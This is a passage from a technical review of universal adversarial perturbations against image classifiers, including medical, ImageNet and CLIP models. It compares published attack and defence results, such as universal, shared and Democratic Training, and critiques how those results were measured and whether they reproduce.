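
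### Five rounds on medical images

Hirano and colleagues applied the same protocol to their three Inception V3 networks and repeated it five times, computing new perturbations in every round. They used L2 perturbations of the same sizes as they had used against the undefended networks. Accuracy on clean test images did not change.

| Task | Fooling rate before | After five rounds | Target class | Targeted success before | After five rounds | Baseline without attack |
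|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 70.2% | 13.1% | Neovascularisation | about 95% | about 25% | about 25% |
| Chest | 81.7% | 46.7% | Pneumonia | about 95% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Skin | 92.2% | 82.1% | Melanoma | about 95% | about 30% | about 10% |

Retraining worked best on the retinal scans, but most of the remaining errors were on normal scans. The new perturbation still made the network diagnose macular oedema in about 40% of them. Normal scans make up a quarter of the test set, so they account for roughly 10 of the 13.1 points.

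After the fifth round of retraining, the chest network classified most of the perturbed X-rays as normal. Its fooling rate of 46.7% is close to the 50% maximum for a perturbation that makes the network put every X-ray in one class. Before retraining, the perturbation made the network swap the two classes. Retraining stopped this, but the network missed most cases of pneumonia under attack, so the large improvement in the fooling rate is not good evidence of robustness.

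A similar effect may explain much of the small drop on skin images. After the fifth round the dominant class was melanoma, which limits the fooling rate to about 89%. That limit is 8 to 10 points lower than for the two rare classes that had dominated earlier. The fooling rate fell by a similar amount, 10 points, so retraining may mostly have changed which wrong diagnosis the network gave. The dominant class had already changed to actinic keratosis in the third round and benign keratosis in the fourth.

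Retraining was much more effective against targeted attacks. On the retinal and chest tasks, the new perturbations put no more images in the target class than the network did without an attack. On skin images, the network still classified about 30% of ordinary moles and about 20% of benign keratoses and vascular lesions as melanoma. Part of the difference is probably that an untargeted attack can switch to another class when retraining blocks the first one. The targeted perturbations for skin and chest were also only half as large as the untargeted ones. Hirano and colleagues tested retraining with one target per task, so it is unclear how well the networks would resist other targets.

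Their abstract concludes that retraining increased robustness in very few cases. This fits the untargeted results on skin and chest images, but understates how much retraining helped against targeted attacks.

### Why a fixed pool helps so little

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network overfits to the pool of perturbations, because they stay the same while the weights change. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation in their 2021 survey. Ordinary adversarial training keeps computing new perturbations against the current weights, whereas the 2017 protocol trains for five epochs on perturbations computed for the old weights.

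Computing a new universal perturbation from scratch for every batch would solve this but take far too long. Two methods, both first released in 2018, avoid this delay in different ways.

### One perturbation that changes with the network

Universal adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, looks for weights w that keep the loss low under the worst universal perturbation:

minimise over w the maximum over ‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ of (1/m) Σ J(xᵢ + v, yᵢ)

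The method keeps and updates one perturbation v throughout training, because a perturbation that worked against the previous weights is a good starting point for the next update. For each batch, it adds v to the images and changes the weights to lower the average loss. It then moves v by a step of length ξ along the sign of the average gradient and projects it, as in the attack from the same paper.

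Mummadi and colleagues doubt whether a perturbation updated this way can change fast enough as the network's weights change. But each step is as large as the maximum size allowed for an entry of v, so any entry can go from one limit to the other in two batches. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the problem, although a single step may approximate the worst perturbation poorly.

Computing separate gradients for the weights and the perturbation v doubles the training time. A faster version computes both in one backward pass and takes barely longer than ordinary training. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under a new universal attack, with an L∞ budget of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet.

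| Network and dataset | Training | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Single-image, one sign step | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Single-image, seven sign steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Universal | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
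| AlexNet, ImageNet | Universal | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | Universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

Shafahi and colleagues recomputed the attack against each trained network, with full access to its weights. On CIFAR-10, the universally trained network lost only 1.7 points of accuracy under attack. On AlexNet, the attack reduced accuracy by 7.5 points, compared with 52.5 points without the defence, but the defence had already lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.9 points. They also trained a ResNet-101 on ImageNet and report 74.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary network.

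Training against strong single-image attacks also protects against universal perturbations, since a universal perturbation within the budget is one of the patterns a single-image attack could produce. But on CIFAR-10 this training lowered clean accuracy by eight points and took about four times as much computation as universal training. According to Shafahi and colleagues, it isn't feasible on ImageNet with a budget of 10.

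The main test used the same kind of averaged gradient as the training. A second test used the DeepFool-based loop, which was weaker and left the CIFAR-10 network at 93.3% accuracy. Neither test rules out that a stronger attack would lower accuracy further.

### A separate perturbation for each class

In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed that a universal perturbation harms some classes more than others. On an undefended ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell for every class except birds. A single perturbation therefore gives the network little training against attacks on some classes. Their version of universal training keeps one perturbation per class and adds it to the training images of that class. It updates the weights and the perturbations from the same backward pass.

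They compared this with their own implementation of universal adversarial training, using an L∞ budget of 8/255. On a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 89.8% to 94.8%, and clean accuracy from 94.4% to 94.9%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of similar small images, accuracy under attack rose from 71.8% to 74.0%. On ten ImageNet classes it rose from 81.3% to 90.4%, although clean accuracy fell from the undefended network's 97.6% to 91.0%.

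The test attack uses a single perturbation for all classes, since an attacker would not normally know the class of each future image. Judging by their comparisons, Benz and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each trained network, but they do not say so explicitly. They call the network almost immune because its accuracy fell by only 0.1 points under this one attack. The attack may also be weaker than that of Shafahi and colleagues, since it left an undefended wide ResNet with 20.2% accuracy rather than 9.2%, though the two networks differ slightly in depth. The five-point gain that Benz and colleagues report over their own implementation of the earlier method is therefore better evidence than a comparison with the originally published 91.8%.

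### Sharing a perturbation among a few images

In shared adversarial training, Mummadi and colleagues compute new perturbations for every batch but require each one to work on only a small group of images:

1. They split the batch into groups of s images, which they call heaps.
2. For each heap, they compute one shared perturbation with four or five sign steps on the heap's average loss, with a cap on each image's loss.
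3. They train the network on a weighted mixture of the loss on the perturbed images and the loss on the clean ones.

With s = 1, this is ordinary single-image adversarial training. As s grows, each shared perturbation has to work on more images at once, so even the worst one raises the average loss less. The average loss under the worst shared perturbations therefore lies between the losses under the worst universal perturbation and the worst single-image ones. If the few sign steps find nearly the worst shared perturbations, the network is trained against attacks at least as strong as universal ones. This training also reduces accuracy less than training against single-image perturbations does.

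Mummadi and colleagues searched for new universal perturbations against each trained network in a white-box setting. They measured robustness by the L∞ norm of the smallest perturbation they could find that made the network misclassify 75% of images, so a higher value means a more robust network.

| Network and dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Size needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 93.3% | 14.9 |
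| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Shared (s = 64), mild | 93.4% | 22.7 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Shared (s = 64), stronger | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Single-image | 89.7% | 38.1 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | Ordinary | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | Shared (s = 32), mild | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| Wide ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | Shared (s = 32), stronger | 72.7% | 25.6 |
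| Wide ResNet-50, 200 ImageNet classes | Single-image | 71.8% | 23.9 |

A perturbation smaller than the usual budget of 10 raises the undefended ImageNet network's error rate to 75%. After the stronger training, the attacker needs a clearly visible perturbation about three times as large to reach that rate, but the training also lowers clean accuracy by five points. The paper does not give the error rate at a budget of 10, so these results can't be compared directly with the 76.2% for VGG-F.

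The advantage over single-image training is small in these rows, and the measurements are noisy. In one ImageNet setting, increasing the perturbation size used in training from 6 to 8 lowered the measured robustness from 17.4 to 12.7. Differences of two or three levels between methods therefore mean little. The gain over the undefended networks is much larger than this noise.

Mummadi and colleagues also reran the 2017 defence on CIFAR-10, with five rounds of ten perturbations. It gave a worse combination of accuracy and robustness than every variant of adversarial training they tried, against both averaged-gradient attacks and the DeepFool-based loop. It also took 3,118 seconds per epoch, compared with 189 for shared training. Benz and colleagues describe shared training as 20 times slower than ordinary training, but four attack steps per batch would suggest a factor closer to five or six.

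A network that resists universal perturbations may not resist single-image attacks as well. Mummadi and colleagues compared the two on street scenes, using a network that labels every pixel. To succeed, a targeted universal attack needed a perturbation of size 111.7 after shared training, compared with 62.5 after single-image training. A targeted single-image attack needed only 5.9 after shared training, compared with 11 after single-image training. They suggest that an attack on one known image can weaken edges already there, while a universal perturbation can only add a pattern, which is mostly what shared training teaches the network to ignore.

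### Democratic Training

Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, propose a defence that does not compute universal perturbations at all. They convert the activations of a layer into shares pₖ that add up to 1 and calculate their entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy is high if many neurons have similar shares and low if a few have most of the total. With four neurons, equal shares give log 4 (about 1.39), while a single neuron with nearly the whole share gives a value near zero. Sun and colleagues found that targeted universal perturbations lower the entropy in the deep layers, which fits the earlier finding that such perturbations contain dominant features of their own.

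The method makes small changes to clean images that lower this entropy, then trains the network to classify both the changed and the clean images correctly. It needs at most 5% of the training set and took 19 minutes per network on average. Accuracy on clean images fell by about two percentage points.

The headline result is a drop in average targeted success from 79.4% to 2.8% over seven networks. (This rate leaves out images that already belong to the target class, so its baseline is close to zero.) But Sun and colleagues had computed those perturbations before the repair. In an appendix they recomputed the attack against six of the repaired networks, with the same targets and settings:

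| Network and dataset | Before repair | After repair, old perturbations | After repair, new perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 71.4% | 0.2% | 11.5% |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 70.1% | 7.7% | 28.8% |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 58.4% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| MobileNet, sign-language letters | 99.7% | 0.4% | 17.4% |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech101 (objects) | 84.2% | 1.8% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, EuroSAT (satellite images) | 78.4% | 4.8% | 36.9% |
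| **Average** | **77.0%** | **2.6%** | **23.6%** |

The defence still cuts the attack's success rate by more than two thirds, but new perturbations succeed about nine times as often as old ones. Average accuracy under the new attack was 48.6%.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and tries to keep the entropy high. Success on the repaired ImageNet ResNet-50 stayed below 1%. However, these perturbations appear to have been made using the original network. With the entropy term switched off, the attack is the same as the one in the table, but its success rate was 0.1%, which is much closer to the 0.2% for old perturbations than to the 11.5% for new ones. The paper therefore seems to include no test of an attacker who both has the repaired weights and designs the attack around the entropy defence.

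Untargeted attacks are harder for this method to stop because they do not lower the entropy as clearly. The average fooling rate fell from 90.7% to 30.0%, but it was still 55.9% on VGG-19, and clean accuracy fell by 3.4 points. Sun and colleagues describe crafting these perturbations for the original networks and do not report an untargeted attack recomputed for the defended networks, which would probably have a fooling rate above 30.0%.

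Democratic Training was compared with several other defences, but not with universal or shared adversarial training. Fine-tuning much as in 2017, on a fixed pool of ten perturbations aimed at the known target, left a targeted success rate of 22.3% and did not reduce clean accuracy. TRADES, a single-image training method that balances clean accuracy against robustness, reduced targeted success to 2.2%. It kept accuracy under attack at 81.6%, compared with 69.3% for Democratic Training, but lowered clean accuracy by 11 points.

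## What the reported rates have in common and where they differ

The rates in the earlier sections come from experiments that differ in attack, data, perturbation size and measure of success. The table lists these conditions for the main studies. The design years are when the network designs appeared, and a dash marks a rate without a random control for the same setting.

| Study | Inner step | Images and networks (design years) | Norm, relative size | Crafting images | Measure | Random control | Rate |
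|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017 | DeepFool | ImageNet, six (2012–2015) | L2, 4% | 10,000 | Fooling rate | 10% (CaffeNet) | 82.0–90.3% |
| The same | DeepFool | The same | L∞, 4% | 10,000 | Fooling rate | – | 77.8–93.7% |
| Shafahi and colleagues, 2018 | Averaged gradient | ImageNet, two (2014) | L∞, 4% | 5,000 | Accuracy lost | – | 48–50 points |
| Dai and Shu, 2019 | DeepFool | ImageNet, seven (2014–2016) | L∞, 4% | 10,000 | Fooling rate | – | 76.1–87.0% |
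| Hirano and Takemoto, 2019 | Fast gradient | ImageNet, three (2014–2015) | L2, 6% | 40,000 | Targeted success | under 1% | 29.0–74.4% |
| Hirano and colleagues, 2021 | Fast gradient | Skin, seven (2014–2016) | L2, 4% | 7,000 | Fooling rate | 5–17% | 87.6–94.5% |
| The same | Fast gradient | Retina, seven | L2, 6% | 7,840 | Fooling rate | 0–1% | 50.3–72.8% |
| The same | Fast gradient | Chest, seven | L2, 4% | 1,800 | Fooling rate | 2–7% | 49.3–81.7% |
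| Koga and Takemoto, 2021 | None (queries only) | Skin, three (2014–2015) | L2, 4% | 1,000 | Fooling rate | 5–14% | 71.9–78.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | DeepFool | ImageNet, five (2012–2015) | L∞, 4% | 10,000 | Fooling rate | – | 55.0–84.3% |
| The same | Averaged gradient (dynamic maximin) | The same | L∞, 4% | 10,000 | Fooling rate | – | 92.9–98.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | Averaged feature loss | Pathology, one transformer (2020) | L∞, about 8% | 900 | Accuracy lost | negligible | 85 points |

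The DeepFool rows all come from untargeted attacks on ImageNet, while the fast-gradient rows come from targeted attacks or medical images. So the published rates can't be used to tell which of the two inner steps produces the stronger universal perturbation.

A few of the reported rates can be compared fairly. Three studies ran the DeepFool-based loop on ImageNet with the same L∞ budget, number of crafting images and measure, so their rates for the same network should agree. Koga and Takemoto attacked some of the same skin classifiers as Hirano and colleagues, using perturbations of the same size but no gradients. The two ImageNet rows from 2025 cover different attacks on the same networks. Most other pairs of rows differ in several columns, and having few classes also limits how high the rates on medical images can go.

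### Why GoogLeNet's rate fell from 78.9% to 55.0%

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 survey and one table in the 2025 paper on dynamic maximin optimisation copy the published 2017 fooling rate for GoogLeNet, 78.9%, so neither confirms it. Another table in the 2025 paper gives 55.0% for the same loop with the same stated budget and number of images. With 500 crafting images the rate is 15.9%, compared with more than 30% in 2017. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

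The two studies' transfer results help narrow down the cause. The table below covers the four networks that both studies used, and each cell gives the fooling rate from the 2017 study, then the rate from the 2025 study.

| Perturbation computed on | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 / 55.0 | 39.2 / 49.8 | 39.8 / 49.1 | 45.5 / 29.7 |
| VGG-16 | 56.5 / 36.2 | 78.3 / 75.4 | 73.1 / 64.1 | 63.4 / 31.3 |
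| VGG-19 | 53.6 / 36.6 | 73.5 / 64.6 | 77.8 / 74.8 | 58.0 / 30.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 50.5 / 36.0 | 47.0 / 49.2 | 45.5 / 47.5 | 84.0 / 57.4 |

The white-box rates for VGG-16 and VGG-19 are within about three points of the 2017 values. A smaller effective budget, for instance from a mistake in rescaling pixel values, should have lowered those rates too. A fault in the test procedure is also unlikely, because in the same 2025 experiment GAP, an attack that trains a second network to generate perturbations, fooled GoogLeNet on 80.2% of images, close to its originally published 82.7%.

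The 2025 fooling rates for GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 are 14 to 32 percentage points lower than the 2017 rates, whichever network supplied the perturbation. The likeliest explanation is that the 2025 study used differently trained copies of these two networks, which are harder to fool with this loop. Stopping the loop too early on GoogLeNet would produce a weak perturbation, but the 2025 GoogLeNet perturbation fooled both VGG networks about ten points more often than the 2017 one. Early stopping on GoogLeNet also wouldn't explain why perturbations from the VGG networks had so much less effect on GoogLeNet in 2025.

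The stopping rule may still account for part of the gap. Dai and Shu ran the loop until the fooling rate stopped rising, and reached 87.0% on GoogLeNet. Their rates for VGG-16 (77.3%) and VGG-19 (76.1%) agree well with both other studies. Shafahi and colleagues stopped after ten passes over 5,000 images, which left GoogLeNet with an accuracy of 40.7%. Perturbations rarely correct a wrong label, so nearly all the images still classified correctly must have kept their label, and the fooling rate can't have been much above 59%. By the same reasoning, it was at most about 64% on VGG-16, so a short run with fewer images can give low rates on that network too.

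Running one implementation on both copies of GoogLeNet and recording the fooling rate after every pass would separate the two causes. Until someone does this, the 78.9% rate is best read as a single result from one copy of the network.

The averaged-gradient methods have proved easier to reproduce. For stochastic projected gradient descent on VGG-16, Liu and colleagues reported 93.5% and the 2025 paper reports 92.8%. But the 2025 paper also gives two different rates, 90.6% and 88.5%, for gradient aggregation on GoogLeNet with 10,000 images, so a two-point difference between methods is little evidence that one is better.

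### Counting only correctly classified images

The fooling rate includes images that the network had already misclassified before the attack, but some researchers exclude them. They count an attack as successful only if it turns a correct label into a wrong one, and divide the number of successes by the number of images the network originally classified correctly.

Let a be the accuracy on clean images and F the fooling rate. Let S be the share of correctly classified images whose label changes, and W the same share for misclassified images. Then

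F = aS + (1 − a)W

W is at most 1, so S is at least (F − (1 − a))/a. The table applies this bound to some of the rates above. The ImageNet accuracies come from other studies' copies of the networks (for CaffeNet, from its close relative AlexNet), so the bounds in those rows are approximate.

| Attack | Clean accuracy | Fooling rate | Lowest possible S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool loop, CaffeNet, 2017 | 57.8% | 93.3% | 88% |
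| DeepFool loop, VGG-16, 2017 | 71.6% | 78.3% | 70% |
| DeepFool loop, GoogLeNet, 2025 | 69.7% | 55.0% | 35% |
| Dynamic maximin, VGG-16, 2025 | 71.6% | 98.4% | 98% |
| Fast gradient, Inception V3, skin | 87.7% | 92.2% | 91% |
| Fast gradient, Inception V3, retina | 95.5% | 70.2% | 69% |
| Fast gradient, Inception V3, chest | 97.6% | 81.7% | 81% |

The choice of denominator matters most when the network is only moderately accurate and the attack only moderately successful. It hardly affects the rates on medical images, because those networks make few errors. It also hardly affects the highest recent rates on ImageNet, because those attacks change almost every label.

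S probably lies between this bound and the fooling rate in most cases. The network tends to be less certain about images it misclassifies, so their labels should change more easily. But S can exceed the fooling rate. In the invented ten-image example at the start, the perturbation changed the labels of six of the eight correctly classified images, or 75%, while the fooling rate was 70%.

The relative drop in accuracy closely approximates S. It equals S if the perturbation corrects none of the classifier's errors, and is otherwise slightly smaller. Shafahi and colleagues' results for GoogLeNet correspond to relative drops of 42% for the DeepFool-based loop and 72% for the averaged gradient.

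*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* reports this measure for ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways. Universal attacks cut accuracy by 50% for a network trained on ImageNet's labels, by 38% for MoCo v3, which learns its features without labels, and by 77% for the earlier MoCo v1. The same network design can therefore give very different results depending on its training, which supports the suspicion that the GoogLeNet gap comes from different weights.

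### Transfer between ImageNet networks

An attacker without access to a network's weights can compute a perturbation on another network and hope it fools the first one too. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that perturbations computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the five other networks on at least 53% of images. They concluded that such a perturbation would probably fool an unknown network on a new image. Perturbations computed on GoogLeNet transferred least well, fooling the other networks on 39% to 46% of images.

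The 2025 results don't support this ranking. The perturbation from VGG-19 still fooled VGG-16 on 64.6% of images, but it fooled GoogLeNet, AlexNet and ResNet-152 on only 30% to 37%. GoogLeNet's perturbation fooled VGG-16 more often than it fooled AlexNet or ResNet-152. Perturbations still transferred well between closely related networks. Those from VGG-16 and VGG-19 fooled the other network on 64% to 74% of images in both years, and those from CaffeNet and VGG-F did so on 72% to 74% in 2017.

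The DeepFool-based loop had an average white-box fooling rate of 84% in 2017 and an average transfer rate, over all pairs of different networks, of 52%. In 2025 the same averages were 69% and 40%. Dynamic maximin optimisation averaged 96% and 64%. The transfer rate was about 30 points below the white-box rate in all three cases, so dynamic maximin optimisation improved transfer by about as much as it improved the white-box attack.

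Attacking several networks at once helped somewhat. With dynamic maximin optimisation, a perturbation computed on AlexNet and VGG-16 together fooled GoogLeNet on 66.3% of images, compared with 54.0% for one computed on AlexNet alone and 57.2% for one computed on VGG-16 alone. On ResNet-152, the joint perturbation's fooling rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher than that of the VGG-16 perturbation.

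These transfer rates have no control using random perturbations at the L∞ budget. The 10% control for CaffeNet used the smaller L2 budget. Some of the weaker transfer, such as the 22% from AlexNet to ResNet-152 in 2025, could therefore be partly due to the size of the perturbation.

### Transfer between medical networks

Hirano and colleagues found much less transfer on medical images. They computed untargeted L2 perturbations on Inception V3 and tested them on the six other architectures.

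| Task | Inception V3 itself | Other architectures, average | Random control on those networks, average | Norm of the perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | 92.2% | about 45% | 10% | 3,430 |
| Chest | 81.7% | about 10% | 4% | 1,630 |
| Retina | 70.2% | about 2% | 1% | 900 |

Only the skin perturbation had a substantial effect on other networks. The retinal one did barely better than noise.

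Hirano and colleagues suggest that the results differ from those on ImageNet because the medical tasks have only two to seven classes and two of them use grey images. But the observed rates are far below the ceilings of about 50% for chest images and 75% for retinal ones that would apply if every image were classified as the same class. Transfer was also weaker with four retinal classes than with two chest classes, when it should have been stronger if having few classes were the cause.

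Colour fits the results better, because the skin images are the only coloured ones. But the skin perturbation also had by far the largest L2 norm, although the relative sizes were all 4% to 6%, and the order of the norms matches the order of the transfer rates. Skin classifiers are also easier to fool with random noise. Three tasks are too few to separate these possible causes. A simple test would be to convert the skin images to greyscale and repeat the attack with the same norm.

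The comparison with the 2017 study has further problems because that study used DeepFool steps and an L∞ limit. Hirano and colleagues' conclusion that universal perturbations are specific to an architecture is therefore sound for their retinal networks at the size they tested, but too broad in general.

Their targeted perturbations did not transfer to the other architectures, where success rates stayed near their baselines. For the skin and chest images, these perturbations were only half as large as the untargeted ones, which partly explains the difference between the 45% for untargeted transfer and the failure of targeted transfer.

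### What gradient access adds

Koga and Takemoto attacked Inception V3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on the same three medical tasks using only the networks' outputs. Their method is a random search:

1. Start with v = 0 and pick a random smooth wave pattern.
2. Add a small multiple of it to v, and project the result onto the budget.
3. Query the network on all crafting images. Keep the change if it lowers the total confidence in the original labels.
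4. If it doesn't, try subtracting the pattern instead.
5. Repeat up to 5,000 times with new patterns.

For a targeted attack, step 3 keeps the change if it raises the total confidence in the target class. The attacker needs the confidence scores because the predicted label alone would not show small improvements.

Each cell of the table gives two untargeted fooling rates in per cent, first for the white-box attack and then for the query-only attack.

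| Task and norm | Inception V3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, L2 | 92.2 / 78.8 | 91.9 / 71.9 | 87.6 / 76.6 |
| Skin, L∞ | 90.0 / 65.6 | 87.9 / 33.9 | 86.4 / 38.9 |
| Chest, L2 | 81.7 / 41.8 | 72.6 / 51.5 | 49.8 / 50.0 |
| Chest, L∞ | 79.8 / 44.1 | 73.0 / 50.9 | 50.0 / 50.0 |
| Retina, L2 | 70.2 / 31.7 | 71.2 / 5.5 | 72.4 / 40.9 |
| Retina, L∞ | 73.9 / 44.9 | 74.8 / 69.3 | 74.9 / 75.1 |

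On skin images, the white-box attack gained 11 to 20 points under the L2 norm and 24 to 54 under the L∞ norm. On chest images, the query-only attack made the networks label most X-rays as pneumonia, so it never rose much above the one-class ceiling. The white-box attack clearly exceeded that ceiling on two of the three networks. On retinal images, the query-only attack did much worse in four of the six cases, despite the advantage of a relative size of 8% instead of 6%. Where the two methods tie, both rates are at the one-class ceiling, so the ties can't be used to judge the value of gradients.

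The white-box attack used more images for crafting than the query-only attack, as well as using gradients. It used 7,000 skin images, compared with 1,000 for the query-only attack. For the other two tasks, it used about nine or ten times as many images as the query-only attack. Koga and Takemoto found that their fooling rates rose with the number of skin images, so the gaps in the table overstate the value of gradients by an unknown amount.

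Two studies of targeted attacks used the same norms and perturbation sizes, so their success rates can be compared. Minagi and colleagues' white-box perturbations, computed from medical images, had success rates of at least 97.1% for every target on all three networks. Koga and Takemoto's query-only attack had rates of 92% to 98% for neovascularisation and pneumonia, and 61% to 81% for melanoma. Its rates for normal retina, 25% to 29%, were no better than those of random noise.

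Koga and Takemoto suggest that the search has little room for improvement when the target class is abundant. That is reasonable for naevus, which accounts for two thirds of the skin images. It can't explain the failure on normal retina, which makes up only a quarter of a balanced set and which the white-box attack could target on every network.

They also argue that the number of queries hardly matters, because the attacker computes the perturbation only once. But the attack can take up to ten million queries, since each of the 5,000 rounds can query all 1,000 skin images twice. A service that limits or monitors queries could make this impractical, whereas an attacker with the weights doesn't need to query the service.

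### Vision transformers

Recent white-box studies of vision transformers use different measures from the founding studies. Wang and colleagues measured the largest effect on a classifier, an 85-point loss of accuracy on pathology images (a relative drop of 87%), but they used twice the usual L∞ budget.

Whether a transformer is more robust than a convolutional network seems to depend on how they are trained. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, MoCo v3 was less robust as a vision transformer than as a ResNet-50, while DINO, another method that trains without labels, was more robust as a transformer.

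Zhang and colleagues measured how well perturbations computed on four vision transformers transferred to the five convolutional networks in their comparison. With dynamic maximin optimisation, these perturbations fooled the convolutional networks on 39.5% to 54.6% of images on average, depending on the transformer. They fooled ResNet-152 least often, at 23% to 38%. With the same method, perturbations computed on one convolutional network fooled the other four on an average of 59% of images when crafted from 500 images, and 64% when crafted from 10,000. The transformers were only sources in this test, so it does not show how easily a universal perturbation fools a transformer.

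### CLIP, captioning and other tasks

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) trains an image encoder and a text encoder together so that an image and its description get similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers. It can classify images without training on a fixed set of classes, which is called zero-shot classification. The user supplies a short text for each class, and CLIP picks the text whose embedding is closest to the image's.

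*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as the only source for targeted universal perturbations and tests them on other classifiers. The average success rate was 96.5% on CIFAR-10, 94.5% on CIFAR-100 and 67.1% on ImageNet. The high rate on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, is further evidence that a small number of classes does not prevent transfer, although the attack is very different from Hirano and colleagues'.

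The paper also reports a rate of 95.4% for ImageNet, but this counts an attack as successful if the target is among the five highest-scoring classes. The 67.1% figure corresponds to the usual targeted success rate. Success also varied with the target class, from 80.9% for horse to 97.5% for truck on a VGG network for CIFAR-10.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) attack CLIP itself. They use up to 64 CLIP encoders to compute one perturbation that makes the perturbed image's embedding as different as possible from the original's, then test it on other encoders. Their L∞ budget is 12/255, a fifth larger than usual. The perturbation transferred better when they computed it from more encoders.

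Huang and colleagues also measure success on tasks other than classification. Those rates need to be interpreted separately, and averaging over all the tasks would not give a fooling rate. In zero-shot classification, an image has one predicted class, so success means much the same as it does for an ordinary classifier. Image and text retrieval tests whether CLIP still matches pictures with their descriptions. For captioning and question answering, they attack larger systems that pass an image encoder's output to a language model. Success on these tasks depends on how the experimenter scores the text, because a caption can change without becoming wrong and a question may concern a detail that survives the attack.

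In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) report that universal perturbations were also ineffective against a transformer that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from several photographs. They argue that a fixed pattern cannot adapt to the varied geometry of the scenes. Their own attack generates a new perturbation for each set of photographs. The network does not assign class labels, so this result is little evidence of how robust transformers are as classifiers.
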